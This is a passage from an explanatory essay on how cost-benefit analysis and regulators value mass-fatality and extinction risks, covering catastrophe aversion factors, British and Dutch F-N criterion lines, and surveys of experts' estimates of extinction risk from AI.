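The formula also assumes that survivors exist. Martin and Pindyck suppose that consumption can still have value after a person dies, because heirs or the government receive the dead person's wealth. In their equations, with η at 2, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much after a person's death as before it. This has little effect on the cost they assign to a single death, but it explains why they find that pandemics make preventing recessions more valuable. If money lost its value at death, more deaths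 would leave fewer people to suffer from a recession, and preventing one would be worth less. Extinction would leave no heirs or government to receive the wealth, and nobody to use it.

The 88 percent figure is an individual's willingness to pay, applied to everyone. The person in the previous section's example would pay 87 percent of lifetime wealth to escape certain death. The 87 percent comes from the same formula, with the probability of dying in place of the share of people killed and a VSL of 6.67 times wealth instead of 7. Martin and Pindyck's model therefore treats a disaster that kills 5 percent of people as equivalent to a 5 percent risk of death for everyone, and extinction as equivalent to certain death for everyone.

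Real people might pay much less. Martin and Pindyck cite a 2018 study in which Hugonnier and two colleagues used data on the health and insurance spending of about 8,000 people to estimate a VSL of about $8.4 million. They found that the same people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death. For 340 million Americans, that comes to about $152 trillion, or a little over five years of GDP. This is far more realistic than $3.4 quadrillion, although the country still could not raise it all at once.

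People cannot pay more than they have, so neither 88 percent of consumption nor $152 trillion measures how bad extinction would be. If death were ten times as bad as Martin and Pindyck assume, with a VSL of 70 times lifetime consumption, the loss of utility would rise tenfold, from 7 units per person to 70, but the equivalent fall in consumption would rise only from 88 to 99 percent.

Even when losses are measured in utility, the model gives each death the same weight no matter how many other people die. Chevalier questioned this assumption in Jones's work. Ten disasters in ten different centuries might each kill a tenth of the people then alive, with the population recovering in between. Without discounting, the model assigns those deaths the same total loss as a single disaster that kills everyone, even though humanity survives all ten.

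## Whether many deaths at once count for more than as many deaths apart

A catastrophe aversion factor makes deaths count for more when they happen together. An analyst can use one if they think that one disaster killing everyone is worse than ten that each kill a tenth of humanity. Most versions use an exponent, α. An accident that kills *n* people counts as *n*<sup>α</sup> separate deaths, so each death in it has a weight of *n*<sup>α−1</sup>. If α is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. If α is above 1, each death counts for more in a larger accident.

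| α | 1,000 accidents killing one person each | One accident killing 1,000 | Weight per death if 8 billion die at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1,000 | about 4,000 | about 96 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 million | 8 billion |

With α at 1.2, the disaster that kills everyone is about 1.6 times as bad as the ten smaller ones together. With α at 2, it is ten times as bad. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis treats the one disaster and the ten together as equally bad, as Rheinberger and Treich point out in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2016).

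### A number from the railways

British Rail, which then ran the national railway, adopted an aversion factor in 1994. According to *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013), it used the official road figure of £715,330 per death prevented for accidents over which people have a good deal of control, such as a single fall from a platform. It used £2 million, 2.8 times as much, where a risk affected many people, where they had little control, or where the risk was already high. The multiplier came from the judgement of experienced decision-makers and covered six considerations, only one of which was the potential for catastrophe.

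A flat multiplier of 2.8 stays at 2.8 even for 8 billion deaths. Converting it into an exponent means assuming what size of accident it was meant for. If that was 100 deaths, α is 1.22, and each death in an extinction counts as much as about 160 separate deaths. If it was 30 deaths, α is 1.30 and the weight is about 1,000, and if it was ten, α is 1.45 and the weight is about 27,000. For a crash that kills 30 people, the same three exponents give weights between about 2 and 5, a difference that a railway could tolerate.

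The Dutch limit for industrial sites has an exponent of 2, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. For flood defences, TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes a government advisory committee's proposal to add three times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the yearly toll varies, to the expected number of deaths a year. A 1-in-100 chance of one death and a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100 simultaneous deaths both have an expected toll of 0.01, but under this rule the first scores about 0.3 and the second about 3. TU Delft's own version of this example gives nearly equal scores because its formula treats the 100 deaths as independent. For a 1 percent chance in one year that everyone dies, the score is about 31 times the expected number of deaths.

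These rules give reasonable answers for the accidents they were meant for, but very different ones for extinction. An exponent of 1.2 would raise Jones's figure for removing a 1 percent risk from $100,000 to $9.6 million a person, which hardly anyone could pay. With an exponent of 2, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would count as 64 billion separate deaths, eight times the number of people alive. Almost any project with a conceivable link to extinction would then be either forbidden or compulsory. An exponent chosen for train crashes is unreliable for extinction, because crashes provide no evidence about which exponent is right for a death toll a hundred million times larger.

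### Harm to the survivors

The best reason to give large accidents extra weight is that they do harm a death count leaves out. If a flood kills 100 of the 300 people in a village, the school and the shops may close, and the survivors lose the neighbours who would have helped them. The same 100 deaths spread over a whole country would leave every village working. A large accident can also destroy trust in a regulator or an industry, and a very large one can destroy institutions. The US President and Vice President do not travel together, so that one crash cannot kill both. Rheinberger and Treich doubt that the courts would still be operating after a large asteroid impact.

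The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, an even chance that 400 die, and the certain death of 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case, but Sunstein would deal with the first danger before the others. He thinks that losing two-thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

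These harms are real, but the number of deaths is a poor guide to them. An airliner crash that kills 100 strangers does not destroy a village, while a crash that kills only the President and Vice President could disrupt the whole government. An analyst can count the closed school and the lost output directly as costs of the disaster, but also applying an exponent to the number of deaths would count the same harm twice.

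### The same loss for each victim

Each person who dies in a disaster loses one life, and that loss is no greater because others die too. Giving extra weight to large accidents also means that the same money saves fewer lives. At British Rail's values, the railway would spend £2 million to prevent one death in a large accident, although the same money could prevent 2.8 deaths on platforms if it bought safety there at the lower value used for those deaths.

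An aversion factor can also lead a planner to choose an option that everyone affected would reject. Suppose 1,000 people can either each face an independent 1 percent risk of dying or share a single 0.9 percent risk that kills all of them or none. Anyone who cares only about surviving will choose the shared risk. With α at 2, the expected weight is about 110 for the separate risks and 9,000 for the shared risk, so the planner would impose the more dangerous separate risks. Rheinberger and Treich describe more generally how social rules that respond to the grouping of deaths can violate the Pareto principle, which says that an option everyone prefers is better.

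Sometimes people would rather live or die together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four planes, knowing that one is defective but not which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they divide themselves, but flying together almost eliminates the chance that some will be left to mourn the others. Schelling thought society should encourage them to take the same plane.

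### Equal risks and large accidents

Wanting to share risk equally can conflict with wanting to avoid large accidents. Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that anyone who judges risks by the number of deaths and prefers individual risks to be more equal must accept a greater chance of many deaths at once.

The proof is easiest to follow with two people whose deaths are independent. The first dies with probability *p* and the second with a lower probability *q*, so both die with probability *pq*. Moving an amount δ of risk from the first person to the second leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged, but the chance that both die becomes:

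(*p* − δ)(*q* + δ) = *pq* + δ(*p* − *q* − δ)

If two people face independent risks of death, and some risk is moved from the person in more danger to the other, the chance that both die rises, as long as the move does not leave the second person in more danger than the first. The chance that neither dies rises by the same amount. In a larger group, the other people's deaths are independent of these two, so the same argument applies to each pair in turn.

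For example, one person might face a 20 percent risk of death and another none, or each might face 10 percent. The equal division creates a 1 percent chance that both die. If α is 2, the expected weight is 0.20 for the unequal division and 0.22 for the equal one, so a planner averse to large accidents would put the whole risk on one person.

In an experiment by Keller and Sarin, 53 people divided a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders. They could reduce every islander's risk of dying to 10 percent, or reduce it to 5 percent for the 50 northerners and leave it at 15 percent for the 50 southerners. All but one chose equal doses, although these make a very high death toll slightly more likely. The standard deviation of the toll is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, which is too small a difference to notice, so the participants almost certainly chose equal doses because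 they seemed fair rather than because they preferred large accidents.

Two studies of another choice produced conflicting results. Hammerton and colleagues, in a 1982 reply to Keeney also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, asked whether it is better for one unidentified person in a group of 100 to die for certain or for all 100 to face independent risks of 1 in 100. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death, an option in which no more than one person can die. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

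Keeney's result depends on the risks being independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) gives an example in which two people face independent risks of death of 4/8 and 2/8, so both die with probability 1/8. If a policy equalises the risks at 3/8 each, the probability that both die can fall to zero, stay at 1/8 or rise to 3/8, depending on how the two risks are linked.

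The risk of an event that kills either everyone or no one is as equal as a risk can be, so Keeney's conflict gives no reason to tolerate it. But someone who cares about a different kind of equality, and objects above all to some people dying while others live, would prefer a 1 percent chance of extinction to the certain death of 1 percent of humanity. I doubt many people still hold that view once they see that it implies this preference.

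### Accidents as signals

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff rejected the exponent altogether in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984). They argued that no function of the number of deaths can adequately describe an accident's impact on society, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. A reactor fault that kills nobody would matter more than a bus crash that kills forty people if the fault revealed a flaw in fifty other reactors and the crash revealed nothing new to engineers. Yet the fault would have a weight of zero at any α.

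Cost-benefit analysis can include this effect without weighting the deaths differently. If the fault shows that a serious accident is ten times as likely as engineers had thought, the analyst should raise its probability tenfold and count the extra expected deaths. For AI, the argument makes small failures more important when they reveal a wider danger, but it adds no weight to extinction itself, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

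### What people choose

Public opinion might still justify an aversion factor, since the VSL is also based on what people want. *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) noted that many government agencies gave large accidents extra weight in the name of public preferences, without evidence that the public wanted this.

Most London Underground passengers in one survey did not think that many deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. London Underground had set up a research programme on safety after a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987. As part of it, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, surveyed people who used both the Underground and cars, in 30 small groups. Of the 222 who answered, only 20 percent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths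 in one Underground accident are worse than the same number in separate ones, while 67 percent disagreed. The groups also compared two safety schemes, each expected to prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years. Only 23 percent preferred the scheme against large accidents, 46 percent preferred the one against small accidents, and 31 percent thought them equally good.

Jones-Lee and Loomes then asked respondents who preferred one scheme how many fewer deaths it would have to prevent, or how many more the other would have to prevent, for the two to be equally good. On average, preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. People valued safety on the Underground more highly than safety on the roads, but Jones-Lee and Loomes traced the difference entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility. Some respondents doubted that money could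 prevent large accidents, because they thought each had its own unpredictable cause, so their answers may reflect both how bad they thought the deaths were and whether they thought the schemes would work.

The researchers later decided that averaging such ratios is misleading, because if half of a group values A at twice B and the other half values B at twice A, the average ratio is 1.25 whichever option comes first. They switched to an index that gives each person's preferred option a value of 1 and the other a fraction of that, which lowered the Underground result from 0.98 to 0.79. *Biased statistic leads to less spending for severe railway accidents* reports research that found the index is biased against people who want more spent on large accidents. Even if it is, the Underground study gives no evidence of a premium for large accidents, since the ordinary average also showed none.

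In a 1998 survey of 130 people, 20 percent thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. After a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people, the share rose only to 23 percent in a follow-up survey of 150 people. In 2003 the rail industry's safety body dropped the higher value for large accidents. Two larger surveys in 2006, with 1,033 and 1,957 respondents, however, found a small premium. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, preventing a death in a large collision was worth 1.18 times as much as preventing one in a single-victim accident, far below British Rail's figure of 2.8.

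Rheinberger asked people to choose between road safety policies that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people they killed. The choices implied an α of 0.84, which means that an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 48 separate deaths. Participants said they held the authorities responsible for repeated small accidents but saw rare large ones as a matter of chance. If the same α applied to 8 billion deaths, each would count for about a thirty-eighth as much as a separate death, which is no more believable than a weight of 96.

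The review by Rheinberger and Treich lists 19 sets of results on choices about lives. Thirteen show a preference for risking large accidents, three show aversion to them, and three are mixed. One of the three findings of aversion comes from only 22 senior French officials, and another from a study that included nuclear accidents, which people dread more than car crashes.

The wording of a question can also reverse the answer. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. When the outcomes were worded as lives saved, 72 percent of respondents chose the certain result, but when the same outcomes were worded as deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble. In a later version that gave both the deaths and the lives saved,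 43 percent chose the certain result.

All the choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. They are decent evidence against the claim that the public wants extra weight on large transport accidents. But we can learn almost nothing about extinction from them, especially since people find it hard to feel the difference between very large numbers of deaths, an insensitivity that planners have no obligation to copy.

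### Extinction and very large accidents

The harms that justify extra weight for large accidents fall on the survivors. They would be enormous in a disaster that killed 90 percent of humanity, but extinction would leave no survivors to suffer them. A factor based on these harms therefore loses its justification at extinction, where its value is highest.

In a 2004 book, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner valued preventing human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion. He multiplied 12 billion people by a VSL of $28 million, which he had set high to reflect the horror of extinction. That is 3.5 times the VSL of about $8 million that Rheinberger and Treich give for the EPA, and it corresponds to an α of only about 1.05. Posner did at least adjust the VSL explicitly for extinction, but the size of his adjustment is a judgement, not based on any measurement.

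An exponent on the number of deaths does not capture the belief that extinction differs in kind from other disasters. With α at 2, killing everyone is only about 2 percent worse than killing 99 percent of people, because the rule depends on the number of deaths and not on whether anyone is left. Extinction could also happen without any early deaths. If everyone became infertile tomorrow but lived out a normal life, humanity would end within about a century, and an aversion factor would give that outcome no weight. Nearly all of the 8 billion people now alive will die over the same period anyway, so the two futures differ in whether anyone comes after them.

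## How regulators limit the frequency of accidents with many deaths

A regulator can limit how often large accidents may happen instead of giving extra weight to each death in them, and can do so without putting a price on a life. The usual tool is the F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. The regulator draws a criterion line on the same graph and treats any system whose curve rises above it as intolerable, or at least as needing a special justification.

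### From a list of accidents to a line

An analyst starts by listing the accidents that could happen at a site, with a death toll and a frequency for each. An invented chemical works might have four:

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency a year | Frequency of at least that many deaths (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom fire | 2 | 1 in 500 | 0.00262 |
| Burst tank | 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.00062 |
| Explosion | 60 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 |
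| Toxic cloud | 200 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.00002 |

The last column adds up the frequencies from the bottom. The explosion and the toxic cloud would each kill at least 60 people, so F at 60 is 0.0001 + 0.00002, or about once in 8,300 years. On a graph, F falls in steps as the number of deaths increases and drops to zero after 200. Adding up F for every whole number of deaths gives the expected number of deaths a year, here 0.019.

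Frequencies and death tolls both vary by many powers of ten, so analysts plot them on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten. On those axes this criterion line is straight:

F = *L*/N<sup>α</sup>

*L* is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and the slope of the line is −α. At a slope of −1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and at −2, a hundred times rarer. A regulator sets the whole line by choosing its slope and one point on it, called the anchor.

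### The British anchor

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 statement of how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes decisions, proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's staff later assumed a line through this point with a slope of −1. Since 50 × 1/5,000 is 0.01, the line is F = 0.01/N. The invented works is below the line at every death toll. At 50 deaths, for example, its frequency is 0.00012 a year and the limit is 0.0002.

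HSE based the figure on a political decision about Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where people lived close to large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that the risk after improvements was just tolerable. HSE directly applies the resulting criterion only to major industrial sites, and warns that it may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

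The criterion is not legally binding. HSE describes its figures as "not intended to be rigid benchmarks", and the law requires operators to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major hazard sites and since withdrawn, called the 2001 figure the only societal risk criterion adopted in the UK. It also said that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, meaning those that are a concern only because many people could die at once.

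### The steeper Dutch line

The Dutch line for industrial sites starts lower and has a slope of −2. Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), a decree on hazardous sites, required authorities to compare each site's risk with three points on it:

| Deaths in one accident | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
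| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

The hypothetical plant far exceeds the Dutch line, which allows an accident with 200 or more deaths once in 40 million years. Its toxic cloud is 800 times more frequent than that.

The Dutch government never made the F-N line a binding limit, however. An authority could approve a site above the line if it explained why. The binding legal limit applies to the risk to a single person at a fixed place near a site, whose chance of dying from an accident there may not exceed 1 in a million a year.

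National rules stopped prescribing the F-N curve on January 1, 2024, when the Environment Act took effect, a change that NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) had described in advance. Authorities must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, but they can use maps of the areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. According to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), an evaluation had found that F-N curves did not match the way administrators and citizens think about danger. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid*, a draft decree from 2026, keeps the duty to consider accidents with ten or more deaths.

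Some local authorities still use the line. South Holland, a densely populated province with a lot of heavy industry, is one of them. Under its *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (Provincie Zuid-Holland, 2023), officials compare most new permits with the old points. If a site is above the line, they repeat the calculation with extra safety measures. If it is still above, the provincial executive decides whether to accept the risk.

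### Why set a limit as well as a price

Cost-benefit analysis sets no maximum on the risk an activity may impose. Suppose a factory has a 1 in 100 chance each year of releasing a toxic cloud that would kill 200 of a town's 100,000 residents. That is two expected deaths a year. At £1.65 million per death prevented, the 2008 value in HSE's guidance for inspectors, removing the risk is worth £3.3 million a year. If the only remedy is to move the factory, and this costs the equivalent of £50 million a year, the cost is about 15 times the benefit. The factory would not have to move even if costs counted as grossly disproportionate only when they exceeded ten times the benefit.

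A limit on each person's risk would not force the factory to change either, because each resident faces a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year and HSE's limit for members of the public is 1 in 10,000. But the chance of 50 or more deaths is fifty times the British limit, so under the F-N criterion the factory must become safer or close. HSE combines different kinds of rule partly because it believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable because they are too likely, or because the consequences are too extreme "however small the likelihood of the risk being realised".

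Enforcing the limit can mean saving fewer lives overall. At £1.65 million per death prevented, the £50 million could save about 30 lives a year elsewhere, while moving the factory saves two. A regulator who insists on the move has decided that the residents' claim to protection from a disaster they did not choose outweighs those other lives. Reasonable people disagree about that decision, and a cost-benefit calculation cannot settle the dispute because the dispute is about whether to follow the calculation.

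Limits are also practical because an inspector can compare a factory's F-N curve with a limit line before anyone has proposed a safety measure or estimated its cost. Cost-benefit criteria apply to safety measures and do not directly assess the risk itself, as DNV's *Risk criteria* (2017) points out.

### Two systems on the wrong sides of the line

Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997) that judging risks by criterion lines gives unreasonable and inconsistent results, because a curve fails if it rises above the line at a single point, however far below the line it is everywhere else. They did not dispute that large accidents matter.

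Take the British line, F = 0.01/N, and two systems. System A has only one kind of accident, which kills ten people and happens 0.0011 times a year. The limit at ten deaths is 0.001, so A fails by a tenth. System B has accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, with frequencies that put its curve exactly on the line all the way. B passes. Their expected deaths a year are:

A: 10 × 0.0011 = 0.011

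B: 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) = 0.075

The system that passes kills almost seven times as many people on average. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* uses a similar pair to show that two systems can both just pass yet differ in expected deaths by a factor of 7.5.

Aversion to large accidents does not justify the verdict. With α set to 2 in the aversion factor, A scores 0.11 a year and B about 20. Someone who especially dreads large accidents therefore has even more reason to prefer A, which can never kill more than ten people at once.

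The inconsistency appears when a regulator groups systems differently. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) uses a looser line, F = 1/N. One plant has 0.1 accidents a year that each kill ten people, and another has 0.01 accidents a year that each kill 100 people. Each plant is exactly on the line. If an inspector assesses them together against a combined limit of 2/N, their combined accident frequency reaches at most 55 percent of the limit, because each plant reaches its own limit at a different death toll. If both types of accident became 50 percent more frequent, each plant would fail separately, but together they would pass at 83 percent of the limit. A company could therefore change the result by merging two sites on paper, without making anyone safer.

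### Minimising expected harm instead

Evans and Verlander propose choosing the option with the least expected harm. An analyst assigns a harm to each possible death toll, multiplies it by the frequency of accidents with that toll, and adds up the results. If harm is the number of deaths, A scores 0.011 and B 0.075. The two plants score 1 each and 2 together, so grouping them makes no difference. A regulator can still set an upper limit by capping the total.

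The analyst also has to state openly how much worse large accidents are. A criterion line with a slope of −2 implies the same weighting as an aversion factor with α = 2. Høj calculates that if a single death is valued at 7 million Swiss francs, this weighting adds about 69 billion francs of indirect harm for an accident that kills 100 people and nearly 7 trillion for one that kills 1,000. For comparison, world output is below 100 trillion francs a year. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents directly.

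HSE's guidance for inspectors, since withdrawn, moved towards this approach. HSE told them to rely mainly on expected deaths, because research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra weight. The guidance put the top of the tolerable range at the equivalent of 75,000 deaths per million years, or 0.075 a year, which is the expected toll of system B. Under this cap, A would pass easily and B would only just pass, which is a far more sensible result.

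### The defence of the lines as a first check

Regulators can answer that they use the lines to decide what to examine more closely, not to make the final decision. Under the inspectors' guidance, the closer a site came to the intolerable boundary, the more thorough its assessment had to be. B lies on that boundary, so it would have received close attention even though it passed. Officials in South Holland value the calculation partly because it shows which accidents contribute most to the danger. According to TU Delft, Dutch authorities also had to justify accepting a site's risk when it was below the line.

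This defence mostly works for the way regulators have used the British and Dutch lines. A mistaken alarm about A takes up some engineers' time, and nobody closes a plant for exceeding the line by a tenth. But the defence fails if a regulator treats passing as proof of safety, because B would then not be examined further. Accepting the defence also means accepting Evans and Verlander's main point, because a regulator who uses the line only as a first check needs some other method, such as expected harm, to make the decision.

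### From 50 deaths to 8 billion

Anyone can extend a straight line on a graph. At 8 billion deaths, the British anchor gives these limits:

| Slope | Calculation | Highest tolerable frequency of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01 ÷ 8 billion | about 1 in 800 billion a year |
| −2 | 0.5 ÷ (8 billion)² | about 8 in 10<sup>21</sup> a year |

At a slope of −2, *L* is 0.5 because the line still has to pass through the anchor at 50 deaths.

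Even the looser limit is extremely strict. An extinction risk of 1 in 800 billion a year amounts to 0.01 expected deaths a year, as many as the guardrail on the rural bend would prevent, so eliminating the risk would be worth the same $142,000 a year to all of humanity. Under the criterion, an activity that exceeded this limit would be intolerable almost regardless of its benefits. A 1 percent risk of extinction from AI spread over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 800 million times the limit. The chance that an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation hits the Earth is about 1 in 700,000 a year, more than a million times the limit, although many such impacts would leave survivors.

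### What a clean record can prove

If an accident has a probability *p* each year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is about *e*<sup>−*pT*</sup>. This falls to 5 percent when *pT* is about 3, so showing with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below *p* takes about 3/*p* years without an accident. For the British anchor of 1 in 5,000 a year, that means 15,000 years of records, which inspectors could collect in 15 years by watching a thousand similar sites. For extinction at 1 in 800 billion, it means 2.4 trillion years, more than 170 times the age of the universe. There is only one humanity to observe, and anyone alive to check its record will find no extinction, whatever the risk was.

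Tests cannot show that a system meets a yearly risk limit of 1 in 800 billion. Engineers sometimes calculate very low probabilities by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. If a dangerous situation arises once a year and four independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, all four fail together once in a trillion years, which is just within the limit. But a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of a flaw that disables all four would raise the risk to 800,000 times the limit. To show compliance, engineers would have to show that the yearly chance of such a flaw is below 1 in 800 billion, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

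Regulators can still use the lines for industrial sites, even though no site has run long enough to test the strictest point on the Dutch line, 1 in a billion a year for 1,000 deaths. Engineers can calculate a site's risk from the number of people living nearby and the failure rates of tanks, valves and pipes, which they have seen fail many times. The result may be wrong, but much of the data behind it comes from experience. Nobody has comparable data on the steps that would lead to human extinction.

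Extending the limit to extinction is much harder to defend. Its starting point is a decision by British ministers about one industrial area, and HSE doubted that the figure would apply even to a burst dam. Changing the slope from −1 to −2 makes the limit 160 million times stricter, and no evidence about accidents supports either slope at that scale. The limit also gives the same result for an activity with a real extinction risk of 1 in a trillion a year and one with a real risk of 1 in 100. Nobody could show that either complies, so a regulator who demanded proof would have to stop both.

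An activity may be safe even if nobody can prove that its risk is this low, so critics of AI cannot use the missing proof as evidence that extinction is likely. Nor does the absurdity of the limit give developers evidence that AI is safe. But if the risk from AI is anywhere near 1 in 1,000 a year, it hardly matters exactly how a regulator extends a line drawn for chemical works. A line a million times looser than the extended British one would still allow a risk of only 1 in 800,000 a year, and the risk from AI would be 800 times higher. The argument would then be about whether the estimate is right and whether the benefits could ever justify an exception.

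## Where the probabilities come from

Besides a price on death, a cost-benefit calculation needs two probabilities: the chance of the harm without a safeguard and the chance with it. For a guardrail, engineers can get both from accident records by comparing similar bends with and without one. Drug regulators are nearly as well placed. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that doctors already know what liver damage looks like, so regulators mainly need to find out how often a new drug causes it. No such records exist for human extinction, so every published probability of extinction from AI is a judgement. These estimates range from well below 1 percent to almost 100 percent.

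### Asking AI researchers

The best-known estimates come from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed them in autumn 2023 and put one of three questions about extinction to each:

| What is the chance that... | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
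| human inability to control future advanced AI causes it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but they were assigned at random, so the wording is the most likely explanation. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which wording had a far larger effect. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, and were much lower when the question gave example odds for other unlikely events.

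All three questions also cover "disempowerment", in which people might lose control of their future but stay alive. Multiplying a VSL by the 5 percent therefore counts some survivors as deaths. The mean answer to the question about AI advances is more than three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Using the mean instead of the median more than triples the estimated value of AI safety, with no new evidence about AI.

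Only 15 percent of the people invited took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who already feared disaster, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 people that suggested AI researchers are not concerned about this threat. Asking a different audience can also raise the estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50 percent among people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard and were asked almost the same question as the one that produced the 5 percent figure.

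### Experts and practised forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together experts and superforecasters, people who have been unusually good at predicting short-term events. The median AI expert estimated a 3 percent chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, while the median superforecaster estimated 0.38 percent. Multiplying these probabilities by a VSL of $10 million makes removing the risk worth $300,000 per person using the experts' estimate and $38,000 using the superforecasters'.

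Part of the gap comes from different views of how fast AI would improve. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters saw a 13 percent chance that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or have a similarly profound effect on the economy. If only AI that powerful could cause extinction, their 0.38 percent estimate of extinction risk implies a risk of up to about 3 percent once such AI exists. They have already underestimated the pace of AI progress in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* notes that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. A superforecaster who now expects very powerful AI soon should probably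 raise the 0.38 percent estimate.

The experts' better record on AI progress does not show that they are right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 tournament questions with known answers, on subjects from AI to climate technology, and the Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Discussion does not reliably produce agreement either. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent.

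### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

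| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures include disasters that leave billions of survivors. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for a catastrophe of this size, and the superforecasters' was about a sixth. Applying those proportions to the 10 percent gives an extinction risk of about 2 percent, but this estimate is rough because it multiplies one guess by another.

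A looser definition of catastrophe seems to produce much higher estimates. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports a study by MIT and the University of Queensland in which experts estimated a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. The researchers took more care than most. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts answered anonymously over three rounds, reading one another's reasoning and revising their estimates each time.

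*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists three higher estimates from individual researchers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 percent but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

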